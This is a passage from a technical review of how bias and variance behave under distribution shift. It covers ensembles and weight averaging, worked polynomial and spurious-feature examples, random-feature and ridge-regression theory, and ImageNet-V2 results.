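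The result may also depend on how error is measured. Yang and colleagues used only squared error on CIFAR10-C, so their results don't show whether bias would account for most of the increase under the logarithmic loss, which classifiers normally use. For that loss, they used a different decomposition, in which the average prediction comes from averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. In networks trained on 10,000 clean images, total error under this loss rose and then fell as width increased, the pattern they expect when variance dominates. Their estimator for this loss also tends to overstate bias and understate variance.

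The networks were small by current standards and were trained from scratch on small photographs. The corruptions are synthetic and leave the object in place, so the experiment is good evidence about one kind of covariate shift, in which familiar objects become harder to recognise. It does not directly address cases where the relation between input and output changes.

### Variance and distance from the training data

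Ramé and colleagues derive a formula for how variance depends on the distance between training and test inputs. They assume a very wide network, which behaves approximately like a Gaussian process. Its kernel K measures how similarly the network treats two inputs. With training inputs X, the variance at a test input x is

var(x) = K(x, x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, x)

They simplify this by assuming that every training input has the same similarity to itself, λ, and almost no similarity to any other training input. The matrix K(X, X) is then close to λ times the identity matrix, so that

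var(x) ≈ K(x, x) − Σ K(x, x_i)² / λ

The sum runs over the training inputs x_i. K(x, x) is the variance before training, and each training example reduces it by an amount that depends on its similarity to x. For example, if K(x, x) and λ are both 1 and three training inputs have similarities to x of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the variance is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.34. If all three similarities are 0.1, the variance is 0.97.

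For n training inputs, the average over a test set can be written as

average variance ≈ (n/2λ)·MMD² + λ_T − (n/2λ)·β_T

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between the training inputs and the test inputs. λ_T is the average similarity of a test input to itself, and β_T is the average squared similarity between different test inputs. Neither λ_T nor β_T depends on the training data, so for a given test set, variance rises as the MMD increases.

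The assumptions are strong. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that a trained network tends to treat groups of similar examples alike, which violates the assumption of dissimilar training inputs, and they only sketch how the result might extend to that case. They also fix the training sample and the initial weights and let everything else vary between runs, such as the order of the examples and the training settings. The formula applies only if the runs differ as much as draws from the Gaussian process would.

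Even if all of this holds, the formula doesn't show that variance is larger than bias, because bias also grows with distance from the data. Far from the data, the bias of a Gaussian process is the gap between its prior mean and the true function. If the true function is drawn from the same Gaussian process, its expected squared distance from the average prediction is var(x), so squared bias and variance are equal on average at every input. If the true function departs from the prior mean by more than the kernel implies, bias is larger.

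So variance can grow as the formula describes while bias grows faster, and the measurements on CIFAR10-C fit this. The bias formula that Ramé and colleagues derive also allows this, because it includes an integral over inputs that never occur in training. Their conclusion that variance dominates on unfamiliar inputs depends on assuming that pre-training or something else keeps this integral small.

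### Averaging as a test

An ensemble gives indirect evidence about how much of the error is variance. Ramé and colleagues write the expected squared error of an average of M models as

squared bias + (1/M)·variance + ((M − 1)/M)·covariance

The covariance measures how much two models' predictions deviate together, in the same direction, from the average prediction. Averaging their predictions therefore removes only the part of the variance that the models do not share.

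In the earlier example of a flat, the squared bias was 400 and the variance 50. If the runs are independent, the covariance is zero, and averaging five models reduces the expected error from 450 to 410. If the covariance is 30, the error falls only to 434, and adding more models cannot bring it below 430. Models that share a training sample and differ only in their seeds have a covariance equal to the part of the variance that comes from the sample. An improvement from averaging therefore shows that some of the error was variance, but a lack of improvement can come from either bias or covariance.

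Ramé and colleagues ran this comparison on DomainBed, a benchmark that includes five real image collections, each divided into several domains. OfficeHome, for instance, contains art, clip art, product pictures and photographs of the same kinds of object. They started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, trained it on all domains but one and tested it on the remaining one, taking each domain in turn. According to earlier measurements by Ye and colleagues, diversity shift dominates in all five collections. Ramé and colleagues also tested on ColoredMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label, but the strength or direction of that relationship varies between domains.

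| Test data | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of 20 networks averaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PACS | 85.5% | 88.0% |
| VLCS | 77.6% | 78.7% |
| OfficeHome | 67.4% | 70.5% |
| TerraIncognita | 48.3% | 51.0% |
| DomainNet | 44.1% | 47.4% |
| ColoredMNIST, all three domains | 51.7% | 51.3% |
| ColoredMNIST, domain with colour reversed | 10.3% | 9.9% |

Averaging improved accuracy on all five DomainBed collections, so some of the error there was variance. Mean accuracy rose from 64.6% to 67.1%, so averaging removed about 7% of the errors. This figure is not an estimate of how much of the added error was variance, because averaging usually improves accuracy on familiar data too, and accuracy does not split into bias and variance as squared error does.

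The remaining errors also include some variance. On the art domain of OfficeHome, averaging 20 networks whose final layers started from the same weights gave 66.1% accuracy. When the final layers started from different weights, averaging 20 networks gave 67.5% and averaging 60 gave 68.5%. The networks with different starting weights made less similar errors, so averaging removed more of their variance.

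Ramé and colleagues propose averaging the networks' weights instead of their predictions, which gives a single network that needs less compute to run than the ensemble. If the weights are close enough together, its predictions approximate those of the ensemble. The best version combined 60 runs and reached an average accuracy of 68.0%, compared with 65.6% for single networks prepared in the same way.

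Ramé and colleagues tested whether weight averaging succeeds because it finds flat solutions, as other researchers had proposed. A solution is flat if small changes to its weights hardly affect the error. If flatness were the reason, the success of weight averaging would be little evidence about variance. The test used an optimiser designed to find flat solutions. On the art domain of OfficeHome, its networks were about as flat as weight-averaged ones but less accurate. Weight averaging also reached lower accuracy when the averaged networks were trained with this optimiser (66.7%) than when they were not (67.3%). These results make the variance explanation more plausible, as does the similar improvement from averaging predictions.

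Averaging did not help on ColoredMNIST. In the domain with the colours reversed, colour indicates the right label in only about a tenth of the images, so a model that followed colour alone would get an accuracy near 10%. The networks evidently all learned the same spurious feature, so an average of twenty of them still follows colour.

Invariant risk minimisation, a training method meant to favour features that relate to the label in the same way in every domain, scored 58.5% on the reversed domain when the experimenters chose the model settings using data from that domain. It scored 10.2% when they used data from the training domains instead. The improvement therefore depended on information about the test domain, as one would expect for persistent bias.

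### Ensembles inside and outside the training range

Theory supports using ensembles under covariate shift if the test inputs stay within the training support. *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly, 2026) studies a relative of the random forest. The model randomly divides the input space into cells and predicts the average output of the training examples in the same cell as the test input. An ensemble uses several random partitions and pools the examples from all the cells that contain the test input.

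The bound on the variance depends on the average of 1/(n·s), where n is the number of training examples and s is the share of the training distribution that falls into these cells. With 10,000 examples and a share of 1%, the model averages about 100 neighbours and the term is 0.01. If the shift moves test inputs to regions where the share is only 0.01%, the model has about one neighbour and the term is 1. Adding partitions reduces this term by enlarging the region from which the model draws examples. It also admits less similar examples, so the bound on bias grows, though only logarithmically with the number of partitions. Adding partitions can change the bias because the method pools examples before it averages them, whereas an ordinary ensemble averages finished predictions.

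If the slope of the true function is bounded, the expected squared error falls as n^(−2/(2 + γ)). Without a shift, γ can equal the number of input variables, and a severe shift makes γ larger. Reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as much data when γ = 2 and 1,000 times as much when γ = 4. The error still goes to zero as the amount of data grows, so both bias and variance disappear.

Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly prove that a large enough ensemble achieves the best possible rate for one class of severe shifts, whereas a single tree's cells seem too small to achieve it. The noise term in their bound grows with the number of partitions, so the bound guarantees that error falls faster as the sample grows, but not that it is smaller at every sample size.

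They also cite experiments in which ensembles outperformed single models on corrupted images, financial losses from a later period, and brain signals that changed as the user tired. The improvement on corrupted images is compatible with the CIFAR10-C result, where variance also rose, though less than bias.

Ensembles are less informative when the test inputs go beyond the training range. Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, trained networks to predict a molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms. Each ensemble had ten networks trained on the same data from different starting weights. Each network also predicted its own squared error. The researchers added the average of these predictions to the variance between the ten energy estimates, and checked whether the sum matched the ensemble's actual squared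 error.

They used two kinds of shift. In the first, they tested on molecules that were absent from training. In the second, they trained on the lower-energy half of each molecule's arrangements of atoms and tested on arrangements above the 55th percentile of energy.

On the unseen molecules, the match between predicted and actual error hardly changed. On the higher-energy arrangements, the relative mismatch grew about fourfold for networks trained only on accurate energies. It grew about sevenfold for networks pre-trained on approximate energies, which take less compute to calculate, although the pre-trained networks made smaller errors. For both kinds of network, the actual errors were larger than the ensemble predicted. A correction fitted on in-distribution data did not solve the problem.

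Most of this error must be common to all ten networks. The ensemble's expected squared error equals the squared error that the networks share plus a tenth of the variance between them. On the higher-energy arrangements, the squared error tended to exceed the predicted total, which already includes the whole variance between the networks, so a tenth of that variance cannot account for it. Label noise does not explain it either, because a given method of calculating a molecule's energy always returns the same value. But the ten networks shared their training data, so the common error includes the variance due to the choice of training sample as well as squared bias.

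Disagreement between the networks still helped identify which predictions were likely to be worst, although it underestimated how wrong they were. Tolloso and colleagues found that the ensembles ranked errors better on the higher-energy arrangements than on familiar ones, because errors on the higher-energy arrangements varied more in size. No measure of disagreement can reveal an error that all members share. Detecting such an error requires correct answers for some of the shifted cases, or outside knowledge about them.

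### What varies between the runs

A language model usually picks each word at random according to its predicted probabilities, so one trained model can answer the same question differently each time. The variance between these repeated answers is a third part of the total variance, besides the parts due to the training sample and the seed.

Suppose the expected squared error is 10, of which 4 is squared bias, 3 is variance from the training sample, 2 is variance from the random seed and 1 is variance from sampling the answer. The variance from whatever the experimenter holds fixed counts as squared bias, on average over the possible choices of the fixed sample and seed.

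| What varies | Apparent squared bias | Apparent variance | Apparent share of bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training sample, seed and sampled answer | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Seed and sampled answer | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| Sampled answer only | 9 | 1 | 90% |

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has no variance by the measure in the last row, even if half of all training runs would produce a model that answers correctly. Repeated sampling measures how consistent one model is, not whether retraining would help, so its split of error into bias and variance is not comparable with one based on several trained models.

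Yang and colleagues varied the training sample, and their estimate also includes the effect of any differences in seed between their networks. Less variance can therefore be mistaken for bias than if they had varied only the seed, which makes their finding that bias dominates more convincing. Tolloso and colleagues varied only the seed in their energy ensembles, so the error their members share is an upper limit on squared bias as defined here. The variance formula of Ramé and colleagues also leaves out the variance due to the training sample. Including it would increase the variance, but we still couldn't tell whether bias or variance is larger without measuring bias under the same conditions.

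### When each term dominates

The added error is mostly bias when separate training runs make the same mistakes, and mostly variance when they make different ones. Suppose that colour and shape both predict the label perfectly in the training data. A share q of training runs produces models that rely on colour, and the rest produce models that rely on shape. In the test data, shape still predicts the right label, but colour always predicts the wrong one.

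Suppose a right prediction counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and a fraction q of runs rely on colour and so predict wrongly. The average prediction is then 1 − q, so the squared bias is q² and the variance is q(1 − q), which add up to an expected error of q. The share of the error due to bias is therefore q²/q = q. If 10% of runs rely on colour, bias makes up 10% of the error, and if 95% do, it makes up 95%.

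This also explains why averaging helps in some cases and fails in others. A large ensemble that takes a majority vote is almost always right if fewer than half of the runs rely on colour. If more than half do, it is almost always wrong and can do worse than a single model picked at random. The networks trained on ColoredMNIST were close to the extreme where every run relies on colour. Ramé and colleagues, citing D'Amour and colleagues, mention the opposite situation, underspecification, in which models with similar in-distribution accuracy behave differently on shifted data. A spurious feature therefore produces mostly bias only if training reliably yields models that rely on it.

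If only the right answers change, all the added error is bias. If the mix of inputs changes within the training support, thin coverage often adds variance, since each prediction depends on few examples. It can also add bias if the model has to average over examples that are not very similar to the test input.

Outside the support of the training data, the split between bias and variance depends on how much a method's predictions vary from one training sample to another. Decision trees trained on different samples of flat sales would all undervalue a villa worth 2,000 by a similar amount, so nearly all their error would be bias. High-degree polynomials fitted to the same samples would lack the same information about villas, but their predicted prices would vary widely, so much of their error would be variance.

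With labelled test cases, one can measure how often two separately trained models are both wrong. In the example with colour and shape, each model errs with probability q, and both err with probability q², which is the squared bias. If each model fails on 60% of the cases and both fail on 36%, then bias makes up 60% of the error (0.36/0.60). Averaging more models of the same kind will not remove that part of the error.

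## Why the best model can be simpler on shifted data, and when it is not

If averaging several models does not remove the error on shifted data, a developer may try a smaller or larger model instead. Two small, exactly solvable examples show three mechanisms that can favour the simpler model. In much of the theory of very wide models, these mechanisms are absent or weaken as the model grows, and larger models then do better on shifted data too.

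### Polynomials fitted to five points

Suppose the true value of y equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. A researcher measures y once at each of the points −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and fits polynomials of degree 0 (a constant) to degree 4 by least squares. The table gives squared bias plus variance, where the variance comes from the noise in the five measurements.

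| Test inputs | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 | Best degree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average over the training points | 0.502 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 1 |
| x = 1.5 | 1.002 | 0.261 | 0.296 | 0.492 | 2.76 | 1 |
| x = 3 | 1.002 | 4.04 | 4.86 | 31.4 | 1,607 | 0 |

The true function is a straight line at the training points, so every polynomial of degree 1 or higher has zero bias there, and each extra coefficient adds only 0.002 to the average variance. Testing on data like the training data therefore gives little reason to prefer the straight line, whose error is 0.004, to the quartic, whose error is 0.010.

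Beyond x = 1, all polynomials of degree 1 or higher continue the straight line on average. They predict 1.5 at x = 1.5 and 3 at x = 3. The true value is 1 at both points, so their squared bias is 0.25 at x = 1.5 and 4 at x = 3. The constant predicts 0 on average, so its squared bias is 1 at both points.

The variance depends on how heavily a prediction weights the individual measurements. The quartic passes through all five points, and at x = 3 it predicts

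35y₁ − 160y₂ + 280y₃ − 224y₄ + 70y₅

where y₁ to y₅ are the measurements from left to right. The weights add up to 1, but their squares add up to 160,301. Multiplying by the noise variance of 0.01 gives a variance of about 1,603. For the straight line the weights are −1, −0.4, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4, and the variance is only 0.038. Variance therefore makes up most of the error of the cubic and nearly all of the error of the quartic at x = 3, while bias makes up most of the error of the other three.

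With 10,000 measurements at each point instead of one, every variance falls by a factor of 10,000. The quartic's variance at x = 3 is then 0.16, and bias accounts for most of the error in all five polynomials. The constant is still the best at x = 3, with an error of about 1, compared with 4 or slightly more for the others. More measurements at the same points cannot show that the line stops rising.

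The constant has the lowest error at x = 3 only because of how the true function happens to continue. If y kept rising with x, the constant's error there would be about 9 and the straight line's would be 0.038, even with one measurement per point.

Being far from the training data does not by itself make a simpler model better. Suppose the true function is y = x + 0.2x² everywhere. The straight line then has an average error of 0.011 at the training points, compared with 0.006 for the quadratic. At x = 3 the errors are 2.93 and 0.86, so the more complex model has a larger advantage there.

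Farther from the training data, the error from leaving a term out and the error from estimating it grow by the same factor. The part of x² that no straight line can reproduce at the training points is p(x) = x² − 0.5. If the true coefficient of x² is a, leaving the term out adds a²·p(x)² to the squared bias. Including it adds (0.01/0.875)·p(x)² to the variance, where 0.875 is the sum of p(x)² over the training points. Since both contain p(x)², the quadratic is better than the straight line wherever p(x) is not zero if |a| is above about 0.107, and worse if |a| is below that. A shift in the inputs therefore does not affect the choice between these two models, as long as the relation continues unchanged.

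### A feature that reverses

Bias can also rise with complexity when there is no variance. Let c, e and d be independent random variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let y = c + e. A linear model with unlimited training data can use c and a second feature s, which equals y + d in training and −y + d at test time.

A model that uses c alone predicts c and misses e, so its mean squared error is 1 in both training and test. A model that uses both features can subtract c from s, which leaves e + d in training. The best estimate of e is half of that sum, so the model predicts ½c + ½s and its error falls to 0.5. At test time, the best prediction from the two features is ½c − ½s. The model still predicts ½c + ½s, which differs from the best prediction by s, and the mean square of s is 3.

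| Features used | Squared bias in training | Squared bias at test | Mean squared error in training | Mean squared error at test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| c and s | 0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| s | 0.17 | 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |

The squared bias in the table is the gap to the best prediction from both features, and the remaining 0.5 in each error is noise.

The model with both features does best in training but much worse than c alone at test time. Simplifying a model protects against a spurious feature only if it removes that feature and keeps the stable one. If a developer allows only one feature and chooses the one that better predicts y in the training data, they will choose s, and the resulting model has the largest test error of the three (last row).

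The relation also has to weaken considerably before the extra feature does harm. If s equals k·y + d at test time, the mean squared error of the model with both features is

1.5 − 1.5k + 0.5k²

This error is 0.5 at k = 1, where nothing has changed, and 0.875 at k = 0.5. It exceeds 1, the error of the model with c alone, only when k falls below about 0.38. In this example, a feature that keeps half of its relation to the output is therefore still worth using.

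### When each mechanism favours the simpler model

When bias persists under shift, a simpler model is better if added complexity no longer lowers the bias on the test data but still raises the variance. Suppose a larger model is better in-distribution because it removes 3 units of squared bias and adds 1 unit of variance. If both models have a squared bias of 20 on the shifted data, the larger one only adds variance, so the smaller one is better there. In the polynomial example at x = 1.5, squared bias is 0.25 for every degree from 1 to 4, while variance rises from 0.011 to 2.51. The best degree is the same as in-distribution, because the higher degrees did not reduce bias there either.

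When variance grows with distance from the training data, a simpler model is better if the variance grows faster for flexible models than for rigid ones, and the difference exceeds the bias that flexibility removes. High-degree polynomials fitted to a few noisy measurements meet this condition. More training data of the same kind or a penalty on large coefficients reduces this variance.

When a complex model uses its extra capacity to fit a spurious feature, a simpler model does better on shifted data if three conditions hold. The feature must improve predictions in training beyond what the stable features allow, its relation to the output must weaken enough at test time, and the simpler model must be unable to use the feature. More data of the same kind don't help, because they contain the same relation. The slope in the polynomial example has a similar effect at x = 3. The trend doesn't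 continue beyond the training range, and the constant avoids the error only because it can't represent a slope.

### Networks that choose an algorithm

Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how the best network size changes under distribution shift in *Unlock the Power of Algorithm Features*. Their network takes descriptions of an optimisation problem and an algorithm, and predicts whether the algorithm suits the problem. They generated the problems by combining mathematical operators at random, and ran each algorithm 20 times on each problem to find which algorithm did best.

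The training data covered 10,000 problems and ten algorithms. Wu and colleagues multiplied the number of units in every hidden layer of a reference network by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, in steps of 0.1. When only the mix of problems changed between training and testing, the best network had 90% of the reference network's hidden units. When the test data contained new algorithms, the best network had 70%, whether or not the problems changed too. Networks smaller than that did worse because, according to the researchers, they could not capture how problems and algorithms relate.

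The direction of the result fits the idea that a model should be simpler when it has to extrapolate further, since a new algorithm is probably less like the training data than a problem that combines familiar operators in new proportions. Reducing the width of the hidden layers to 70% leaves only 49% of the weights between two of them, because the number of those weights is the product of the two widths.

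However, this result comes from one simulated task, and 90% is only one step below the reference. The widest network had three times as many hidden units as the narrowest, so much wider networks might behave differently. The researchers also did not separate bias from variance, so the experiment doesn't show which mechanism caused the result.

They also derive an upper bound on the test error. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

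test error ≤ training error + C · R · (χ² + 1)^(3/4) / n^(1/4)

Here n is the number of training pairs, R is the product of the limits on the size of each layer's weights, and C collects the remaining factors. The chi-square divergence χ² measures the shift and equals the integral of p_test²/p_train, minus 1. If training inputs are spread evenly over a region and test inputs are spread evenly over a sixteenth of it, χ² is 15 and the shift multiplies the last term by 16^(3/4) = 8. The shift also multiplies the weights' contribution, and Wu and colleagues conclude that developers should avoid overly complex models when the shift is large.

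The bound supports that advice only weakly, and the experiment is better evidence. The bound is an upper limit on the error, so the error need not rise when the bound does. It depends on the size of the weights, not their number, and a wide network can have small weights. It is uninformative for inputs outside the training support, where p_train is zero and χ² is infinite. The step that introduces χ² is also an approximation.

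### Random features under covariate shift

Theory for another class of models suggests the opposite. Yang and colleagues analysed a version simple enough to follow by hand, which fits a linear model to p random combinations of d inputs. They assumed unlimited training data, a true relation that is linear and free of noise, and inputs that vary equally in all directions.

Let γ = p/d, with γ ≤ 1. On average the model recovers a share γ of each true coefficient, so its squared bias is (1 − γ)² as a fraction of the output variance. The random choice of combinations adds a variance of γ(1 − γ) in the same units. They sum to 1 − γ, which falls steadily as the model grows, even though the variance rises until γ = ½.

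The calculation also extends to shifted inputs, although Yang and colleagues did not apply the model to them. If the coefficients have no preferred direction, changing the covariance of the test inputs multiplies squared bias and variance by the same factor, the ratio of the total variance of the test inputs to that of the training inputs. If this ratio is 2, the error is 1.5 at γ = ¼, 1 at γ = ½ and still 0 at γ = 1, so the largest model remains the best.

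Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, prove similar results for a more realistic model with noise, limited data and nonlinear units. They make the following assumptions:

- Training and test inputs follow normal distributions with mean zero that differ only in their covariance.
- The output is the same linear function of the inputs in both settings, with noise in the training data, and its coefficients are random with no preferred direction.
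- The hidden weights are random and stay fixed. Only the output weights are fitted, with or without a penalty on their size.
- The numbers of training examples, inputs and random features all grow without limit in fixed proportions.

Bias and variance here are over the training sample, its noise and the random hidden weights together.

A shift is hard, in their terms, if it moves variation into directions in which the training inputs varied little. Ordinary linear regression shows the effect. With n inputs, m training examples and noise variance σ², its expected error is

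σ² · n/(m − n − 1) · average of r/λ

where λ is the variance of the training inputs along a direction and r that of the test inputs. Suppose that λ is 4 in a fifth of the directions and 0.25 in the rest. Without a shift the average ratio is 1. If the test inputs instead have variance 1 in every direction, it is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.25. With 100 inputs, 201 examples and σ² = 1, the error rises from 1 to 3.25, and all of it is variance.

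In the random-feature model, squared bias on the shifted data never rises as the number of features grows, provided the shift leaves the overall scale of the inputs unchanged. With ReLU units, this holds even if the scale changes, but with some other units a change of scale can make bias rise as features are added. Variance peaks where the number of features equals the number of examples and then falls. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove this fall for models without a penalty, and their numerical results suggest that variance also falls in models with a penalty. Beyond the peak, larger models therefore have lower error on shifted data and lose less accuracy when the shift is harder.

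For models without a penalty beyond the peak, the two errors lie on a straight line:

shifted error = E₀ + slope × in-distribution error

Neither E₀ nor the slope depends on the number of features. For hard shifts that leave the scale unchanged, the slope is at least 1. Among these models, the one with the lowest in-distribution error also has the lowest error on shifted data. Researchers have observed similar linear relations across image classifiers. In the random-feature model, the relation is far from linear when there are fewer features than examples.

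Tripuraneni and colleagues make assumptions that exclude most of what favoured the simpler model in the two worked examples. The relation between input and output stays the same after the shift and does not bend outside the training data, and no feature is spurious. In the limit they study, the model can learn only linear functions of its inputs, so its predictions cannot swing like a quartic's. Some bias remains even at infinite width because the number of examples per input is limited, but adding features never increases it. The results are strong evidence about wide models under this kind of covariate shift, but they do not address persistent bias from a changed relation or missing inputs.

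### Overfitting that a shift exposes

A model can fit the noise in its training data without much harm in-distribution and still have a large error after a shift. *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Hao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies this in a random-feature model with ReLU units that fits its training data exactly. The inputs have a few directions with large variance and very many with small variance.

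The model fits the noise mostly through the many directions in which the inputs vary little. A new in-distribution input hardly overlaps with the training inputs in those directions, so the noise has little effect on its prediction. The shift adds a random displacement to each input, which can be as large as the input's own variation, while the relation between input and output stays the same. This displacement increases the effect of the fitted noise on predictions. As the training set grows, the excess error (the error beyond that of the best possible model) falls to zero in-distribution but not on the shifted data.

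For a shift of strength τ and noise variance σ², Hao and colleagues prove that the excess error on shifted data is at least a constant times

σ²τ · (p/N + q)

where p is the number of inputs, N the number of random features and q the share of the input variance that lies in the small directions. Widening the model from N = p to N = 10p lowers p/N from 1 to 0.1. It leaves q unchanged, so width can remove only part of the error. Their upper bound also contains terms that do not shrink with width, and the constants in the two bounds are unspecified, so the bounds do not say how large the improvement is.

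In simulations with 40 training examples and 40 inputs, the error on shifted data fell as the number of random features increased. Averaging two models also reduced the error, though by less when the models already had many features. This is expected if adding features and averaging models both reduce the variance from the random features.

Hao and colleagues assume that the best model for the training distribution is nearly correct at every possible input, including those far outside the training data, which rules out almost all persistent bias. In the polynomial example, this would mean that the best fit between −1 and 1 is also nearly right at x = 3. They also assume that the shift is independent of the individual inputs. In earlier theoretical work, Hao and Zhang found that more parameters increase the error when an adversary instead chooses each displacement to mislead the model.

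Theoretical work by Sagawa, Wald, Zhou and their colleagues reaches the opposite conclusion, that larger models may rely more easily on spurious features. This does not contradict the result on random displacements, because a spurious feature's relation to the output changes on shifted data, while displacing the inputs leaves their relation to the output the same.

### The best penalty on large coefficients

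The number of parameters is only one way to control complexity. Ridge regression keeps all of them and adds a penalty, so that it minimises

mean squared error + λ · (sum of squared coefficients)

A common measure of a fitted model's complexity is its effective number of parameters, the sum of v/(v + λ) over all directions of the inputs, where v is the variance along each direction and λ is the strength of the penalty. With 100 inputs of variance 1, this number is 100 without a penalty, 50 at λ = 1 and 10 at λ = 9. A larger λ gives a simpler model, so if shifted data always favoured simpler models, the best λ would always rise under shift.

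It does not, as Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) show in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*. They first take a case in which the relation stays the same and the true coefficients are random with no preferred direction. The best penalty is then

λ = (number of features / number of examples) / signal-to-noise ratio

With 100 features, 200 examples and a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, the best λ is 0.1. The formula for the best λ does not include the test distribution, so changing the covariance of the inputs does not change the best penalty. Similarly, the shift did not change whether the straight line or the quadratic was better, because it multiplied the error from leaving out the quadratic term and the error from estimating it by the same factor.

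When the true coefficients are fixed, the best penalty can be negative. A negative penalty enlarges the fitted coefficients instead of shrinking them, so the best model is more complex than the one without a penalty. Patil and colleagues prove that this can happen under covariate shift when there are more features than examples. In their simplest case, the training features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the noise is low, and the test inputs vary mainly along the direction that determines the output.

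With 1.5 times as many features as examples, the exact fit with the smallest coefficients recovers on average only two thirds of each true coefficient. This bias causes large errors when test inputs vary along the important direction. A negative penalty on coefficient size removes some of the bias but adds variance.

A changed relation between input and target can also favour more shrinkage if the relation weakens or less if it strengthens. Suppose that y = x in training, that x has variance 1 and that the data are unlimited, so that any error in the estimate is bias. Ridge regression with penalty λ estimates the coefficient as 1/(1 + λ). If the true coefficient falls to 0.5 at test time, the best penalty is 1, which shrinks the estimate to 0.5. If it rises to 2, the best penalty is −0.5, which raises the estimate to 2.

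Patil and colleagues also saw the best penalty fall on real data. They used ridge regression to predict the numerical value of handwritten digits and removed some digits from the test set. The best penalty was 1.03 with all digits present, 0.48 without fours, 0 without threes and fours, and −0.48 without twos, threes and fours. One likely reason is that the remaining digits are larger on average, so shrinking the predictions towards zero adds more error.

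Patil and colleagues also prove that, with the best penalty for the test distribution, the error rises with the ratio of features to training examples under any covariate or regression shift they consider. This mainly means that, with a suitable penalty, adding training examples does not increase the error on shifted data. It does not show that models with fewer features are better, because the theorem holds the signal-to-noise ratio fixed, whereas removing a feature from a real model may remove part of the signal. The paper also does not offer a way to find the best penalty without knowing the test distribution.

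### Whether added size still lowers test bias

Yang and colleagues suggest making networks deeper for corrupted photographs, the opposite of Wu and colleagues' advice. They base this on a comparison of networks with 18, 34 and 50 layers built from the same blocks. Bias fell and variance rose with depth on both clean and corrupted images. On clean images, the variances differed by only about 0.01, much less than the biases did, so deeper networks usually had lower error. Yang and colleagues also warn that very deep networks may eventually do worse, once the added variance exceeds the reduction in bias.

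These recommendations are compatible if a larger network lowers test bias for photographs but not for algorithm selection. Blurring a photograph of a dog doesn't change the correct label, and much of what a deeper network learns from clean photographs probably remains useful. The algorithm-selection network had 100,000 training pairs but descriptions of only ten algorithms. A wider network may have fitted details that happened to separate those ten but were irrelevant to new ones. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on the data behind these recommendations.

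A developer with labelled examples of the shifted data can check whether a larger model still helps by estimating squared bias and variance from pairs of networks at several sizes. If squared bias falls with size by more than variance rises, the larger model is better. If squared bias stays level, the choice depends on variance alone, which may fall once networks are wide enough. If squared bias rises with size, the larger model has probably learned a pattern that fails on the shifted data, and removing the feature that pattern relies on may work better than shrinking the model.

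According to Pichler and Hartig, the best model complexity depends on how similar the training and test data are, but the similarity of the inputs alone is not enough to determine it. In the polynomial example, either the constant or the straight line is best at x = 3, depending on how the true function continues.

Using a larger model and using a simpler one can both be good advice, because effective complexity can fall as parameter count rises. Tripuraneni and colleagues show that, if the shift doesn't change the scale of the inputs, an infinitely wide random-feature model has the same error as linear ridge regression on the original inputs. The nonlinear units act as an additional penalty, so a model with unlimited parameters can behave like a fairly simple one.

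In the numerical results for models with fewer features than examples, the best penalty under hard shifts was much larger than the best in-distribution penalty. But when the penalty was tuned on the shifted data, the error never rose as the number of features grew. The best choice under these shifts was a model with more features and a stronger penalty. At infinite width, the best penalty was the same with and without the shift.

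Pichler and Hartig describe the automatic adjustment of model complexity as a general principle of machine learning. Developers normally choose the penalty using data that resemble the training set, so the resulting complexity is usually suited to such data. When Tripuraneni and colleagues tuned the penalty this way, the error under hard shifts rose with the number of features over part of the range, even though larger models did better when the penalty suited the shifted data.

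## Evidence from image recognition

Researchers have tested thousands of image classifiers on shifted data, which provides plenty of evidence on whether larger models still do better on such data. However, most of these tests report only accuracy. A drop in accuracy shows that what the models learned did not fully carry over, but it does not show whether the added error is bias or variance.

At 70% accuracy, for example, every training run may misclassify the same 30% of the images, in which case all the error is bias. If each run instead misclassifies a different, random 30%, bias makes up only 30% of the error, as in the earlier example with colour and shape.

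These two cases are the extremes. The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, so at least 30% of the error is bias when the error rate is 30%, and at least 60% is when the error rate is 60%. Accuracy alone establishes only this minimum, which applies to the total error, not to the part that the shift adds. Better evidence comes from checking whether separately trained models fail on the same images, or from identifying the learned pattern that makes them fail.

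### The re-collected ImageNet test set

By 2019, researchers had been comparing classifiers on the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade, and might have tuned their models to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by collecting new test images in the same way as the originals. They took candidate photographs from Flickr, as ImageNet's creators had. Online workers saw 48 candidates at a time for a class such as "goldfish" and marked those that belonged to it. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who marked it. For each of the 1,000 classes, the team chose ten photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test images.

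Models lost 11 to 14 percentage points on the new set, which is now known as ImageNet-V2. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 new images, chance could explain only about one point. Tuning to the old images was also an unlikely cause, because the later models, which had the most opportunity for it, did not lose more. In percent, the accuracies roughly followed

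new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

so each point gained on the old images came with slightly more than a point on the new ones.

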